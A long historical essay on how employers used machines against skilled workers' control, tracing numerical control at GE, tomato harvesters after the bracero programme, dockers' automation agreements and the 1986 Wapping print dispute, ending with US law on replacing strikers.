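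Engineers at General Electric in Schenectady, New York, built one system for programming machine tools, called record-playback, in 1946 and 1947, according to course notes on Noble's *Social Choice in Machine Design*. A machinist made the first part as usual while the machine recorded the movements of its slides and cutter on tape. When the tape was played back, motors repeated the movements to cut another part. The tape held the machinist's decisions about the order of cuts, the speed and the depth, including any that he could not have explained in words. To make a different part, the company needed a machinist to record a new tape.

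Numerical control starts from the drawing. A programmer, usually in an office, works out where the centre of the cutter must go and turns the path into a list of coordinates and speeds. A punched or magnetic tape carries the list to the machine, whose motors follow it while sensors check the position of the slides. The calculation can be long even for a simple shape. Suppose a round disc has a radius of 90 mm and the cutter has a radius of 10 mm. The cutter's centre must follow a circle of 100 mm. If the machine moves only in straight lines, the path is a polygon, and each side strays from the circle by at most

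error = ρ × (1 − cos(π/n))

where ρ is the 100 mm radius and n is the number of sides. To keep the error below 0.01 mm, the programmer needs 223 moves. A machinist with a turntable could cut the same disc without calculating any of them.

The tape also moved decisions out of the shop. In July 1956 Modern Machine Shop, a trade magazine, said that a planner could make a control tape at a desk in one city, and that a factory anywhere in the world could receive a copy by telephone and start cutting. This resembles Braverman's account of managers moving the planning of work into an office. The machinist who had decided how to make a part now loaded the metal, watched the cut and stopped the machine if something went wrong.

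Record-playback would also have reduced machinists' power. If an employer wanted 500 brackets, a machinist had to cut only the first, and the employer could make the rest from the tape, even during a strike. But the employer could not start on a part that nobody had recorded. Numerical control therefore gave employers more control than record-playback only over new parts. This mattered a great deal in a shop whose work changed every week, but little in one that made the same parts for years. Numerical control also made employers dependent on programmers, but these were usually salaried staff outside the machinists' union.

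### Noble's argument

The historian David Noble argued in *Forces of Production* (1984) that record-playback was a workable technology and that American industry dropped it largely because it left too much control with the machinist, not simply because engineers had found the best method. He wrote that physics and materials set limits, but that people choose within them, and in this case the people choosing were managers, military officers and university engineers.

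Noble connected General Electric's choice of numerical control over record-playback to the strikes that followed the war. About 4.6 million American workers struck in 1946, including General Electric's own factory workers, who stayed out for two months at the start of the year. Charles E. Wilson, the company's president, summed up the country's problems that year as "Russia abroad, labor at home". General Electric was developing record-playback in the same period, so the timing fits a wish to depend less on machinists, but it does not explain why the company then preferred numerical control. Noble had better evidence for that from engineers who had worked on the machines. One at General Electric told him that record-playback left the machinist in control of speeds and output, while numerical control gave that control to management.

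Starting in 1949, the Air Force paid the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to develop numerical control. According to the course notes, the military spent $62 million on development over the following decade, but the early machines performed poorly and cost too much for small private firms. This was partly because the engineers had not realised how much machinists knew, and so had expected programming to be easy. A machinist who hears a tool start to chatter, or feels it getting blunt, can slow down, but a machine running from a fixed tape carries on at the same speed.

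In the decision rule, M was higher than the wages saved, as the control argument requires, but the manufacturers were not paying M. James Fallows, who had reviewed Noble's book, pointed out in The New York Review of Books in December 1984 that the early machines were so expensive that companies used them only when the Air Force subsidised them. An aircraft company that accepted a subsidised machine may have been glad to have more control over its machinists, but its decision does not show what it would have paid for that control.

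### What the Air Force was buying

The Air Force had a technical reason to pay for numerical control. Supersonic aircraft had to be as strong and light as possible, and riveted or welded joints added weight and could fail under vibration. According to a 1958 engineering article reprinted by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), the aircraft industry had therefore demanded tools that could cut whole sections from a single plate. Some of these parts had surfaces that curved in several directions at once. A machinist turning handwheels could not easily move a cutter along three or more axes at once with an accuracy of a few hundredths of a millimetre. Record-playback could only repeat what someone had already cut or traced, while numerical control could follow a shape defined only by an equation.

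The idea for programmed machine tools came from trying to make a difficult shape, not from a strike. A Michigan manufacturer of helicopter rotor blades had been calculating points along the blades' curved outline so that machinists could cut accurate templates. He then proposed to the Air Force a machine that would move between the points by itself.

This reply explains why the Air Force backed numerical control, but not why it became the standard for brackets, shafts and plates, which record-playback could have handled. EBSCO's reference article on programmable automation says numerical control succeeded because it solved the problem of automating general-purpose machines and because it gave managers more control. A third reason is that the Air Force had already paid for the development. By the time private firms chose a system, numerical control had received ten years of public money and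 record-playback had been abandoned. A firm could therefore have bought numerical control in the 1960s without disliking machinists.

It is hard to know how far the Air Force itself cared about control over workers. It certainly wanted production that nobody could interrupt, as the British government had when it equipped Enfield. Noble wrote that vital Air Force records had been destroyed before he began his research, so he relied partly on interviews about events twenty or thirty years earlier. He also intended the book as a contribution to the labour movement. The engineers' testimony may still be true, but it is weaker evidence than McCormick's letter, which dates from the month of the strike.

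### Who ran the machines

B. Kuttner, the president of a tool-and-die company in Michigan, objected in the New York Review that Noble had studied the wrong factories. In Kuttner's trade, 90 per cent of firms had fewer than fifty employees, and these small firms used numerical control because it suited batches of 50 to 2,000 parts. He had never seen a shop adopt it successfully without putting an experienced machinist in charge. The machinist in these shops also worked out how to cut the part, so the new equipment gave him more to decide. Kuttner admitted that aerospace companies had separated programming from cutting, but claimed that 90 per cent of the machines were in small shops like those he knew.

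Fallows answered with a 1983 survey by the magazine *American Machinist*. Plants with more than a hundred employees had 60 per cent of the numerically controlled machines, so Kuttner's figure was far too high. They also had 60 per cent of all machine tools, so by then large plants, with their unions and layers of management, were no more likely than smaller ones to have numerical control on a given machine. If control over workers had been the main reason to buy, large plants should have had more than their share, unless small owners wanted that control just as badly. The survey was taken after prices had fallen, so it cannot settle what the first buyers wanted.

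Many of the larger plants also kept machinists, because programs contained mistakes and metal varied. Someone had to run each new tape for the first time, notice if a cut was too deep, and slow the machine or correct the program. In the 1970s manufacturers began to build small computers into the machines, which let people edit programs on the shop floor. Employers decided whether machinists were allowed to do this. The technology made it easier to separate planning from cutting but did not require employers to separate them.

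General Electric tested this at its aircraft engine plant in Lynn, Massachusetts. In the 1960s the plant's numerically controlled lathes produced less than managers had expected, and the company and the union disagreed about the operators' pay. In the late 1960s they agreed to an experiment in which a group of operators ran their part of the shop without a foreman, did more of the planning and received extra pay. In Noble's account, the machines spent more time cutting and the operators produced less scrap. The company ended the experiment in the mid-1970s, and Noble concluded that managers were unwilling to give up their authority over the shop even to get better results.

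The Lynn experiment is stronger evidence for Noble's view than the choice between record-playback and numerical control, because the machines were the same before, during and after it. The shape of aircraft parts therefore cannot explain why General Electric brought back a foreman. Extra pay and the cost of extending the scheme to other departments might partly explain that decision, and the operators, a single group who knew that managers were watching, may have worked unusually hard. But if the gains were as large as Noble believed, General Electric gave up output to keep control. Winner had made the same claim about McCormick, but he relied on a price that was seven times too high.

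## Californian tomato growers after the supply of Mexican workers was cut off

Owners in Manchester and Chicago wanted to save the wages of skilled men who were also going on strike, so it is hard to tell how much the wages and the strikes each mattered. California's tomato growers are a useful comparison because they lost their workers through a government decision, not a strike. Most of the tomatoes that California grew for canning, sauce and ketchup were picked by Mexicans on temporary contracts, who had no union. The government stopped admitting these workers at the end of 1964. Within about five years, machines were harvesting almost the whole crop.

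### The end of the bracero programme

The United States and Mexico set up the bracero programme in 1942 to let American employers hire Mexican manual workers for a season. Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2018), in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, studied what happened when the programme ended and almost half a million workers a year could no longer come. After the Second World War nearly all braceros had worked on farms, usually for six weeks to six months. Flavio Martinez, a former bracero who appears in Science for the People's *No Hands Touch the Land* (1978), remembered earning 10 cents for a 50-pound box of tomatoes. That came to between 70 cents and a dollar an hour, while industrial workers in California averaged at least $2.50.

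President Kennedy believed that braceros held down the pay of American farm workers. A Berkeley sociologist told Congress that its extension of the bracero programme was an attempt to repeal the law of supply and demand, which was like repealing the law of gravity. The evidence was weaker than these claims implied. Kennedy relied mainly on a Labor Department commission that had collected stories of employers underpaying braceros but had not used the government's own farm wage figures. In March 1962 his administration sharply raised the wage that growers had to offer braceros, and the Johnson administration ended the programme on 31 December 1964. The aim was to improve pay and employment for American farm workers by making farm labour scarcer.

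### A machine that few growers wanted

Jack Hanna, a vegetable researcher at the University of California, Davis, began breeding tomatoes for machine harvesting in 1942, according to UC Davis' *Tomato industry saviors*. The engineer Coby Lorenzen joined him in 1949. Because the machine would cut down the whole plant, it could harvest each plant only once, so all the fruit had to ripen together. The fruit also had to come off the vine when shaken and survive the drop into a bin. The historian de la Peña (2013) describes a decade of failures, in which the machine crushed some tomatoes into sauce and colleagues ridiculed the two men. In 1959 they had a thick-skinned, oval tomato called VF-145 and a harvester that could pick it.

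The harvester cut the plants at ground level, shook the fruit off the vines, and carried it past about twelve people who rode on the machine and threw out green tomatoes and clods of earth. Huffman (2012), in *The Status of Labor-saving Mechanization in U.S. Fruit and Vegetable Harvesting*, puts the labour needed for a ton of tomatoes at 5.3 hours by hand and 2.9 hours with the early machine, or 45 per cent less.

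Huffman also writes that the expected end of the bracero programme spurred the research. The dates do not fit this well, since Hanna started in the year the programme began and the industry gave the project little support in the 1950s. But the prospect of a labour shortage motivated Hanna long before it motivated most growers. He had watched one nationality after another work in the fields and thought that some day "we might run out of nationalities to do our hard work".

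The Blackwelder company was selling harvesters by 1961, but growers bought few of them while they could still hire braceros. The Henry Ford's *Contradictory Impacts* (2021) and de la Peña give these figures for California:

| Year | Harvesters | Share of crop harvested by machine |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 25 | 0.5% |
| 1963 | about 60 | about 1% |
| 1965 | 250 | 20% |
| 1966 | 512 | 70% |
| 1968 | over 1,450 | 95% |
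| 1970 | not given | 99.9% |

A rough calculation suggests that higher wages after the loss of the braceros about doubled what a mechanical harvester was worth to a grower. Early harvesters cost about $25,000. One grower, featured in an advertisement, picked 4,290 tons in a season with his. At a dollar an hour for both pickers and sorters, saving 2.4 hours of labour per ton would have saved him about $10,300. In 1965 hand pickers averaged $1.65 an hour and growers paid the sorters on the machines $1.40. At those rates, labour cost $8.75 a ton by hand and $4.06 by machine, so he would have saved about $20,100. Most growers would have saved less, and the calculation leaves out repairs and damaged fruit. A grower who could not find pickers at all also risked losing the crop.

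Growers might also have waited until the machine worked properly. Nearly all the harvesters from the first year of mass production went back to the maker for repairs. To check this explanation, Clemens and colleagues looked at Ohio, where the end of the programme had no effect on tomato growers. Ohio's growers could also have bought the improved machines, but they did not suddenly switch. The comparison is imperfect because the harvester suited California's large, uniform fields, which Ohio mostly lacked.

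Votes in Congress suggest that growers still needed the bracero programme and did not willingly let it end. Support fell sharply in 1963 only among representatives of states that did not rely on braceros. Growers in the early 1960s could use either braceros or machines, and most chose braceros, much as English employers had turned down the American stone-breaker because labour was cheap.

The timing leaves some room for a control motive. Filipino and Mexican grape pickers went on strike around Delano, California, in September 1965, and tomato growers who ordered machines for the 1966 harvest may have worried that their own workers would be next. A comparison with Ohio cannot rule this out, because Ohio had neither the strike nor the loss of braceros. However, growers had already increased their machines from about 60 to 250 by the 1965 harvest, so the rush to mechanize began before the grape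 strike.

### Why farm wages did not rise

Clemens and colleagues used government archives to count the braceros who had worked in each state, then sorted the states into three groups. In the high-exposure group (Arkansas, Arizona, California, New Mexico, South Dakota and Texas), braceros had made up more than 20 per cent of hired seasonal farm workers in 1955. The low-exposure group had some braceros but fewer than 20 per cent, and the remaining states had none. If the policy had worked, farm wages should have risen fastest in the high-exposure group after 1964.

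They tested this with an equation that, in simplified form, is

wage = state effect + date effect + γ × (bracero share in 1955) × (1 after the programme ended, 0 before)

The state effect allows for lasting differences between states, such as Texas and Vermont, and the date effect allows for changes that happened everywhere at once. γ measures how much more wages rose where braceros had been more common. In a standard model of farming, γ should be about 0.4 if farmers could not adjust at all, so wages would rise by 12 per cent in a state that lost 30 per cent of its seasonal workers. If farmers could buy more equipment but not change their methods or crops, γ should be about 0.1, and wages in the same state would rise by 3 per cent.

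The estimate was slightly below zero but not significantly different from it, and the data ruled out both predictions. Wages in the high- and low-exposure groups rose at similar rates, and more slowly than in states that had never had braceros. Growers did not hire more American seasonal workers either. The braceros do not seem to have stayed illegally, since the authorities recorded more than 99.5 per cent of those who arrived in 1963 and 1964 as having gone home.

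Suppose a hand-picked field needs ten workers and a machine-harvested field needs five. With 100 fields and 800 workers, growers can pick 60 fields by hand and 40 by machine. If 200 workers leave, growers can still harvest every field by picking 20 by hand and 80 by machine. Each field still has the number of workers its method needs, so an extra worker is worth no more to a grower than before. As long as both methods are in use and growers can get more machines at the same price, they respond to a shortage by buying machines and do not have to raise wages.

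Growers could replace braceros with machines only for some crops. They had nothing comparable to the tomato harvester for asparagus, strawberries, lettuce and several other crops that had relied on braceros, and they grew less of most of them. Clemens and colleagues describe their evidence on machines as suggestive, and tomatoes are much the clearest example. Their state averages could also hide short-lived wage gains. Martinez remembered 1965 fondly because the piece rate for picking tomatoes jumped that year, before machines replaced the pickers.

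Farm wages rose after 1964, but they rose at least as fast in states that had lost no braceros. The Center for Immigration Studies (2024), which favours less immigration, describes 1965 as a year of transition to higher farm wages and points to the 40 per cent rise, from $1.25 to $1.75 an hour, that the farm workers' union won for grape pickers in 1966. That rise came from a union contract, although the end of the bracero programme may have helped the union by leaving growers with fewer people to replace strikers.

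### The rise in patents

The tomato harvester existed before the shortage, so its spread is evidence that a labor shortage leads owners to adopt machines, but not that it leads engineers to invent them. Hicks argued in 1932 that shortages do both. San (2023), in *Labor Supply and Directed Technical Change*, tested whether shortages lead to invention by counting patents for harvesting and mowing machinery.

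San searched the text of patents for the names of 16 crops and assigned each patent to the crop named first. This produced 2,563 patents by American inventors between 1948 and 1985. Foreign workers did 55 per cent of the seasonal work on lettuce in 1964 but only 2 per cent on tobacco, so the end of the programme should have prompted more inventions for lettuce. San found that for each additional percentage point of foreign labour, a crop had 3.3 per cent more patents a year after 1964 than it would otherwise have had, or 2.3 per cent more if patents are weighted by how often later patents cited them. The average crop had about four patents a year before 1965. A crop with a foreign share about 16 percentage points (one standard deviation) higher gained nearly three more a year.

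The increase in patents began at once and reached its full size within three or four years, which suggests that some inventors already had designs close to ready, as Hanna and Lorenzen did. It lasted for at least 15 years, so inventors were not just patenting old ideas sooner. The effect was stronger for the tasks that took the most labour. This supports Hicks against Salter's objection that expensive labour gives a business no special reason to look for ways to save labour. But a patent does not mean that growers use the machine. Lettuce had the highest share of foreign workers of all 16 crops, and according to Huffman, workers were still cutting it by hand in 2012.

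San also found that farm values fell more in counties that had depended more on braceros, at least within the states that took part in the programme. The new machines did not make up for the lost labour. Landowners would have been better off with the braceros, which fits their efforts to keep the programme.

### Strikes and electronic sorters

The harvester was most useful to growers with a lot of land. University advisers recommended planting at least 125 acres for each machine. The average grower had 45, and would have paid full price for a machine but used it only about a third as much as advised. By 1971 the number of tomato growers had fallen by 82 per cent. The United Farm Workers, the union that grew out of the grape strike, counted 50,000 jobs in the tomato harvest in 1964 and 18,000 in 1972.

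Bruce Hartsough, who chaired the university's agricultural engineering department, said in 2005 that cheaper harvesting had led to much bigger crops, and that the extra work in fields, transport and canneries more than made up for the lost picking jobs. This may be true of the total number of jobs, but the pickers who lost theirs did not necessarily get the new ones. Schmitz and Seckler (1970), in *Mechanized Agriculture and Social Welfare*, estimated that society had gained about ten times what it spent on developing the harvester, before counting the pickers' losses. Compensating the pickers for their lost wages would still have left a large gain. They had no union to demand compensation, so they received none.

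Tomato workers did organise in the 1970s, and by then there was more evidence of a control motive. The United Farm Workers struck against tomato growers in 1974. Two years later growers were fitting harvesters with electronic sorters that picked out green tomatoes by colour, which cut the crew on each machine from 15–20 people to 2–6. After a lettuce strike in 1970, growers had given the university $13,500 towards a mechanical lettuce picker, and its designer said that "the machine won't strike". The dean of agriculture at Davis told a reporter that fear of a strike drove growers to mechanise. Both remarks come from an article by campaigners against the research, and the speakers were university staff, not growers. The lettuce growers' donation is better evidence, although it was small and did not produce a machine that replaced hand cutting.

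### The union's demands

The union set out its position on machines in early 1978, in The Nation's *The Farm Workers’ Next Battle*. It told the regents, the university's governing board, that it did not oppose mechanisation and congratulated the university on its technology. But it said this was only half the job, and the other half was helping the workers whom the machines displaced. James Kendrick, the university's vice president for agriculture, replied that the university did not decide public policy or "compensate losers among conflicting societal interests".

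The union first tried to restrict machines through its contracts. This failed because a grower who agreed to restrictions would find it hard to compete with growers who had not. In 1977 the union supported two bills in the state legislature. One would have required a study of the social effects before the state spent money on mechanisation research. The other would have taxed those who profited from the machines to pay for a fund for displaced workers. Both bills died in committee.

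The union objected especially to public funding. It calculated that the agricultural industry had paid only 6.5 per cent of the university's mechanisation research budget in 1975–76. It counted another 17.6 per cent as public money, although this came from "marketing orders", compulsory levies on growers or processors. If the levies are counted as the industry's money, its share was about 24 per cent, and the state and federal governments paid the other three quarters.

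### Suing over the research

In 1979 the California Agrarian Action Project, a Davis group that campaigned for small farmers and the rural poor, and a group of farm workers sued the university. Science for the People reported that they wanted the courts to stop it from spending public money on research that would reduce farm jobs. Workers have usually fought machines where employers installed them, but this suit challenged the research that produced them. It came too late to save the hand pickers' jobs, which had disappeared about ten years earlier, but the university was still developing machines for other crops.

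The plaintiffs alleged that some regents had improper stakes in companies that benefited from the research, and that using public funds to help private producers was an illegal gift. The university called the suit a politically motivated attack on academic freedom. All but one of the original claims had been dropped or dismissed by the time of the judgment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *UC Ordered to Alter Focus of Farm Research*. The remaining claim relied on the Hatch Act of 1887, which gives federal money to agricultural research stations. In November 1987 Judge Raymond Marsh ruled that the act required the university to give "primary consideration" to small family farmers. He also thought Congress wanted the research to help maintain employment. He gave the university 90 days to produce a plan for changing its research.

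In *California Agrarian Action Project, Inc. v. Regents of the University of California* (1989), the California Court of Appeal reversed the judgment. The Hatch Act did not mention small family farmers, and neither the act nor the Department of Agriculture's rules required the university to check whom its research would help or harm. The judges said a court was not the place to debate national farm policy. They did not decide whether the research had hurt farm workers, and the trial court had made no finding that research paid for under the act had injured anyone. A victory for the plaintiffs would have had limited reach anyway, since all federal money made up only 3 per cent of the research station's budget.

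The campaign won some changes outside court. *From Ketchup to California Cuisine* (Carlisle-Cummins, 2015) credits the bad publicity with forcing the university to open a Small Farm Center in 1979. The Project also helped write a 1985 bill that funded a research programme on sustainable agriculture. Both were mainly for farmers, not the workers who had lost their jobs to the harvester.

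## Dockers who sold their work rules and printers who were dismissed

The tomato pickers had no union when the harvester arrived, so growers could replace them without compensating them. Dockers on the US West Coast had one of the country's strongest unions, and in 1960 they sold their employers the right to reorganise the work. Their union is still powerful. London's newspaper printers had at least as much control over their work, but in January 1986 Rupert Murdoch's News International dismissed about 5,500 strikers and printed its papers without them.

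### The dockers' work rules

Before containers, dockers loaded ships piece by piece. They stacked sacks or crates on a pallet, a winch lifted the load aboard in a sling, and a gang in the hold stowed it by hand. West Coast dockers won coast-wide standards after a long strike in 1934. Their union, now called the International Longshore and Warehouse Union (ILWU), had rules about almost every step. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology Pacific Longshore Industry, 1934-65* (1966), a sling load of many goods could weigh no more than 2,100 pounds. Dockers had to set cargo down on the pier and restack it on another pallet before it went aboard. Each hatch had eight men, but four customarily rested while the other four worked.

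These rules raised the wage bill. They also made machines less worth buying, because an employer who brought in a forklift might still have to pay the whole gang.

The container threatened far more of the dockers' work than the forklift did. A container is a steel box packed inland and lifted by crane from a lorry onto a ship, so dockers never touch the goods inside. Air Freight News reports that ships that had spent a week in port could sometimes leave after a day.

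### The price of the rules

From the early 1950s the Pacific Maritime Association (PMA), which bargained for the shipping and dock companies, offered dockers a share of the gains from mechanisation. In 1959 the employers paid $1.5 million for one year's permission to introduce labour-saving devices. In May 1960 they offered to guarantee dockers' pay in return for a free hand. The union liked the idea, but the two sides still had to agree on what the employers were buying and at what price. They signed a much broader agreement on 18 October 1960.

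Under PMA's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960), employers no longer had to hire "unnecessary men" or have cargo restacked on the pier. They needed only four men in the hold if machines did the stowing, but still six to unload by hand and eight to load by hand. The sling limit still applied only where dockers built and moved loads in the old way. Dockers also had to keep working during disputes unless their health or safety was at risk.

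In return, the employers paid $5 million a year for five and a half years. Together with the money from 1959, this brought the fund to $29 million. If new methods left a fully registered docker with less than 35 hours' work a week, the fund would make up his pay. It also paid for early retirement, lump sums for men who retired at the normal age, and better death and disability benefits. The employers promised not to lay anyone off because of automation. A separate agreement covered pensions, which rose from $115 to $165 a month in 1965.

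The guarantee did not cover work lost to a slump in trade, and benefits would shrink if the fund ran short. The employers could also withhold up to $13,650 for each day of an unauthorised stoppage, roughly one day's share of the annual $5 million. They were therefore paying for fewer strikes as well as for freedom from the work rules.

The employers paid a modest price for the right to reorganise the docks. FoundSF's *Mechanization on the Waterfront* counts about 10,000 full-time dockers on the coast in 1966, so the employers paid roughly $500 a man each year. That was about a tenth of a docker's guaranteed pay, which came to about $5,130 a year for 35 hours a week at the 1960 basic rate of $2.82 an hour.

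At first the employers relied more on their new freedom from the work rules than on new machines. The union complained that output was rising because dockers were working harder, and in 1963 its leader, Harry Bridges, demanded that the employers mechanise faster. It seems the employers' most urgent aim had been to decide for themselves how many men a job needed.

The guarantee was hardly tested because the Vietnam War kept the ports busy, and in 1966 the fund still held $13 million. The union voted to distribute most of it in bonuses of $1,200 each, and the next agreement dropped the 35-hour guarantee. Containers did not yet carry most of the coast's cargo. By 1971 the union was again asking for a guaranteed week's work or pay.

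### Who the agreement left out

The fund protected only men who were already fully registered in 1960. It excluded "B" men, who had partial registration, and casual workers, who took whatever shifts remained. The agreement ran only until July 1966, and the number of men it protected fell as they retired or died. Labor Notes, a magazine for union activists, discussed it in 2026 as an example of making employers pay a "ransom" for new technology, but overstates the protection when it writes that employers had to pay a fixed number of members indefinitely.

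Labor Notes also argues that the protected men felt little urgency about organising the inland depots where other people packed and unpacked the containers. Peter Olney, later an organiser for the union, said that following the work inland "fell by the wayside".

About 12,000 dockers walked out in July 1971. According to the encyclopedia entry *Mechanization and Modernization Agreement 1960*, a court ordered them back, and the contract that followed left "B" men and casuals unemployed. The union's contract had covered about 18,000 people in 1958, so the workforce had probably shrunk substantially, though the two figures may not cover the same groups.

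The dockers who stayed did very well. PMA's *Pay and Benefits Fact Sheet* (2025) puts the average earnings of full-time registered dockers at $243,000 in 2024. The employers publish this figure to show how well they pay, but it also reflects how much damage a small number of dockers can do by stopping work, since nearly everything the inland depots pack for export still has to cross the dock.

Even the union's smaller branches have this power. Schuler (2026), in *More Than 110 Trade Groups Urge Deal as LA-Long Beach Port Strike*, reported on 20 November that about 250 security workers at Los Angeles and Long Beach had authorised a strike. They make up about 2% of the union's workforce there, but if the other dockers refused to cross their picket lines, they could close terminals that handle 85% of Long Beach's cargo and 33% of Los Angeles's.

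The agreement also weakened later objections to machines. When PMA (2019) defended its members' right to modernise in a dispute over a Los Angeles terminal, it cited the 1960 deal as part of a long tradition. Some West Coast terminals now have cranes that need no operator. The number of dockers paid for work in the main local at Los Angeles and Long Beach rose from 7,331 in 2019 to 7,550 in 2022, according to figures quoted by S&P Global (2023). But the count includes anyone paid for even a single hour, and shipping was booming, so the figures do not show how many dockers the ports would have needed without automation.

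### The East Coast strike of 2024

Dockers on the East and Gulf coasts belong to a different union, the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA). In 1960 it also won compensation for containers, in the form of a royalty of $1 a ton on cargo in containers its members had not packed or unpacked. The royalty still exists and brings in more as trade grows, while the West Coast fund was a fixed sum that the dockers had spent within a few years.

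The ILA struck for three days in October 2024, its first coastwide strike since 1977. Estimates of the number of strikers range from 20,000 in Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* to 45,000 in Fortune (2025). The employers' group, the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX), agreed to raise top pay from $39 to $63 an hour over six years. The dockers went back to work and had until 15 January to settle the question of automation.

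Talks broke down in November over semi-automated cranes. On 12 December Donald Trump, then president-elect, sided with the union. Transport Topics' *Port Strike Averted as Dockworkers Ratify New Contract* quotes him as saying the money saved was "nowhere near the distress, hurt, and harm" to workers. The two sides reached a deal a week before the deadline, and nearly 99% of voting members approved it.

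Labor Notes, a union magazine, interprets the employers' motive as control, saying they wanted to "blunt the effect of job actions". The employers spoke of productivity. Both could be true, since a crane that runs without a docker can raise productivity and also keep running during a strike.

USMX's *Master Contract* lasts until 30 September 2030. Its main terms on automation are:

- Employers may not use terminals or container-handling equipment "devoid of human interaction".
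- They may not use remote-controlled cranes to load or unload ships.
- They may use remote-controlled cranes in the container yard, but each new one needs its own operator whenever the yard is serving ships and lorries at the same time.
- Before buying other new technology that affects jobs, they must negotiate staffing with the union. If the two sides cannot agree, an arbitrator decides.
- An employer who breaks these rules pays $10,000 a day into the local royalty fund.

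The union can therefore delay most new equipment for several months but cannot veto it. The rule on operators matters because yard workers at Bayonne, New Jersey, lift and place containers while watching a video feed, and their employer can assign several cranes to one person. Before the contract was public, Labor Notes reported that employers would add a job for every semi-automated crane, including those already in use. But the published contract sets its minimum only for cranes installed after the signing, and existing cranes keep their crews. The Port of Virginia plans to add 36 semi-automated cranes to the 116 it has.

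The ILA nevertheless described the contract as protection against "any forms of automation" in its announcement *Global Union Dockworkers Sign Historic “Lisbon Summit Resolution” That Creates World-Wide Alliance* (2025). About a thousand dockworkers and union leaders met in Lisbon that November and formed an alliance to take industrial action against companies that automate ports anywhere in the world. The alliance addresses a problem California's farm workers had faced, when growers who agreed to limit machines could not compete with growers who had not. Glenn Spencer (2025) of the US Chamber of Commerce replied that a global dock strike could paralyse the world economy.

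### The printers and the Wapping plant

London's national newspapers were mostly in or near Fleet Street. The two main print unions, the Society of Graphical and Allied Trades (SOGAT) and the National Graphical Association (NGA), chose who filled production jobs, how many people worked each shift and who did each task. They could enforce these choices because newspapers go out of date within a day, so a strike of a few hours could cost the owner a whole day's sales.

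Computers threatened the compositors' jobs first. A journalist typed a story on paper, and a compositor retyped it on a Linotype machine, which cast each line in metal. Computer typesetting let the journalist's typing go straight into the page. The unions withstood the new technology at first. Workers at Times Newspapers won a twelve-month dispute in 1978–79 over staffing cuts and direct typing by journalists. The owners then sold the papers to Murdoch.

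Before the Times dispute, the print unions' national leaders had proposed a deal similar to the West Coast one. Members would be more flexible about who did which task in return for job security. Local union officials in Fleet Street, including those in News International's production departments, helped defeat the proposal. Brenda Dean, who led SOGAT during the 1986 strike, recalled in History & Policy's *Going to the Press* (2011) that local officials thought they could carry on as before because they could always stop the paper.

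By 1985 News International was fitting out a plant at Wapping, two miles from Fleet Street. It told the unions that the plant would print a new paper, the London Post. Blissett's *Fatally Divided?*, which draws on interviews with print union officials, reports that News International was secretly negotiating with the electricians' union, the EETPU, to supply a workforce. Both the company and the EETPU denied this to the print unions. The EETPU had a grievance, because a print union had earlier poached many of its Fleet Street members.

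In early September 1985 someone smuggled out a trial copy of The Sun that the electricians had printed at Wapping. One group of print workers then voted by 520 to 306 against a 24-hour strike, and the others also stayed at work. Blissett's interviewees thought a strike then would have been their best chance, because the plant was not ready and Murdoch was short of money. They were explaining their own defeat, but Andrew Neil, who edited Murdoch's Sunday Times, agreed that the company could not have afforded a strike.

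That autumn News International demanded a ban on strikes, an end to the unions' control of hiring, and the right to set staffing and introduce technology as it chose. The print unions refused, and their members voted to strike by 4,377 to 169. The unions then met Murdoch on 23 January 1986, and he insisted on at least 4,000 redundancies. The strike began the next day, and on 25 January the company dismissed all the strikers.

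Legal advice partly explains the timing. News International's lawyers had advised that, since the Employment Act of 1982, a company that dismissed all its strikers did not owe them redundancy pay. SOGAT asked its members at newspaper wholesalers not to handle the company's papers. The High Court ruled that this was unlawful because the wholesalers were not the strikers' employer, then fined the union £25,000 and seized its assets. The company avoided the rail unions by sending its papers by lorry, and the police kept the roads clear. The unions gave up in February 1987. The electricians never got the recognition agreement they had wanted.

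Murdoch had both a wage motive and a control motive. Cutting 4,000 jobs would have saved a lot of money, but a company that wanted only the savings had less reason to ban strikes permanently. Several union speakers at the History & Policy seminar believed that he had designed the terms so that the unions would reject them. Another participant noted that historians had no access to the company's archives, so they lack the kind of private evidence that settled the McCormick case.

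### What the machines did and what the replacements did

*The Wapping Dispute*, a history by the TUC, Britain's trade union federation, counts 670 new printers at Wapping doing work that 6,800 people had done in Fleet Street. By these figures, replacement workers took about 10% of the jobs, and the other 90% disappeared.

Computers account for only part of the 90%. They could replace compositors, but they could not run a press or bundle papers. Some of the jobs disappeared because the company could now decide how many people to put on a press, much as West Coast employers had cut their gangs before they bought many machines. The company also dismissed secretaries and advertising staff, according to CPBML's *Wapping 1986*, though it still needed people to sell advertisements.

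Murdoch demanded at least 4,000 redundancies and dismissed about 5,500 people. If the unions had accepted his terms, up to 1,500 of the strikers might have kept their jobs, and the rest could have claimed redundancy pay. The strikers lost both the jobs and the redundancy pay because the company had replacements ready and a legal reason to dismiss everyone at once.

But the machines also made it easier to find replacements. News International recruited and trained several hundred people in secret, which it could hardly have done with 6,800. It also needed its journalists to type their stories into the new system, so it offered them £2,000 each and free private health insurance to move to Wapping, and said it would dismiss those who refused. Most of them went. In 1960 the West Coast employers still needed thousands of experienced dockers, and one union represented nearly all of them.

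### May an employer automate a striker's job?

Under American law, an employer cannot permanently replace workers who strike over an unfair labour practice, meaning a breach of labour law by the employer. If they strike for better pay or conditions, which lawyers call an economic strike, the employer may permanently replace them with other people, but it is unsettled whether it may replace them with machines. Ben Gantt, a student at Harvard Law School, examined the question in 2026 because he expected AI agents to make it more pressing.

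Employers' right to hire permanent replacements for strikers comes from the Supreme Court's ruling in *NLRB v. Mackay Radio & Telegraph Co.* (1938). The court reasoned that an employer must be able "to protect and continue his business" during an economic strike. But the employer may not discriminate when deciding whom to take back, for example by refusing only the most active union members. This reasoning does not transfer easily to machines, because a crane that takes two years to install does not help keep a port open during a strike, although software might.

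In *NLRB v. Fleetwood Trailer Co.* (1967), the court held that an employer who refuses to take strikers back must show "legitimate and substantial business justifications". It added, without deciding the point, that a job might have disappeared for good reasons unrelated to labour relations, such as a need to improve efficiency. An employer who had installed a new machine would rely on that remark. A federal appeals court has since allowed an employer to refuse to reinstate a striker whose job was no longer economical. In another case, as Gantt reads it, an employer's secret hiring of permanent replacements showed that it was trying to break the union.

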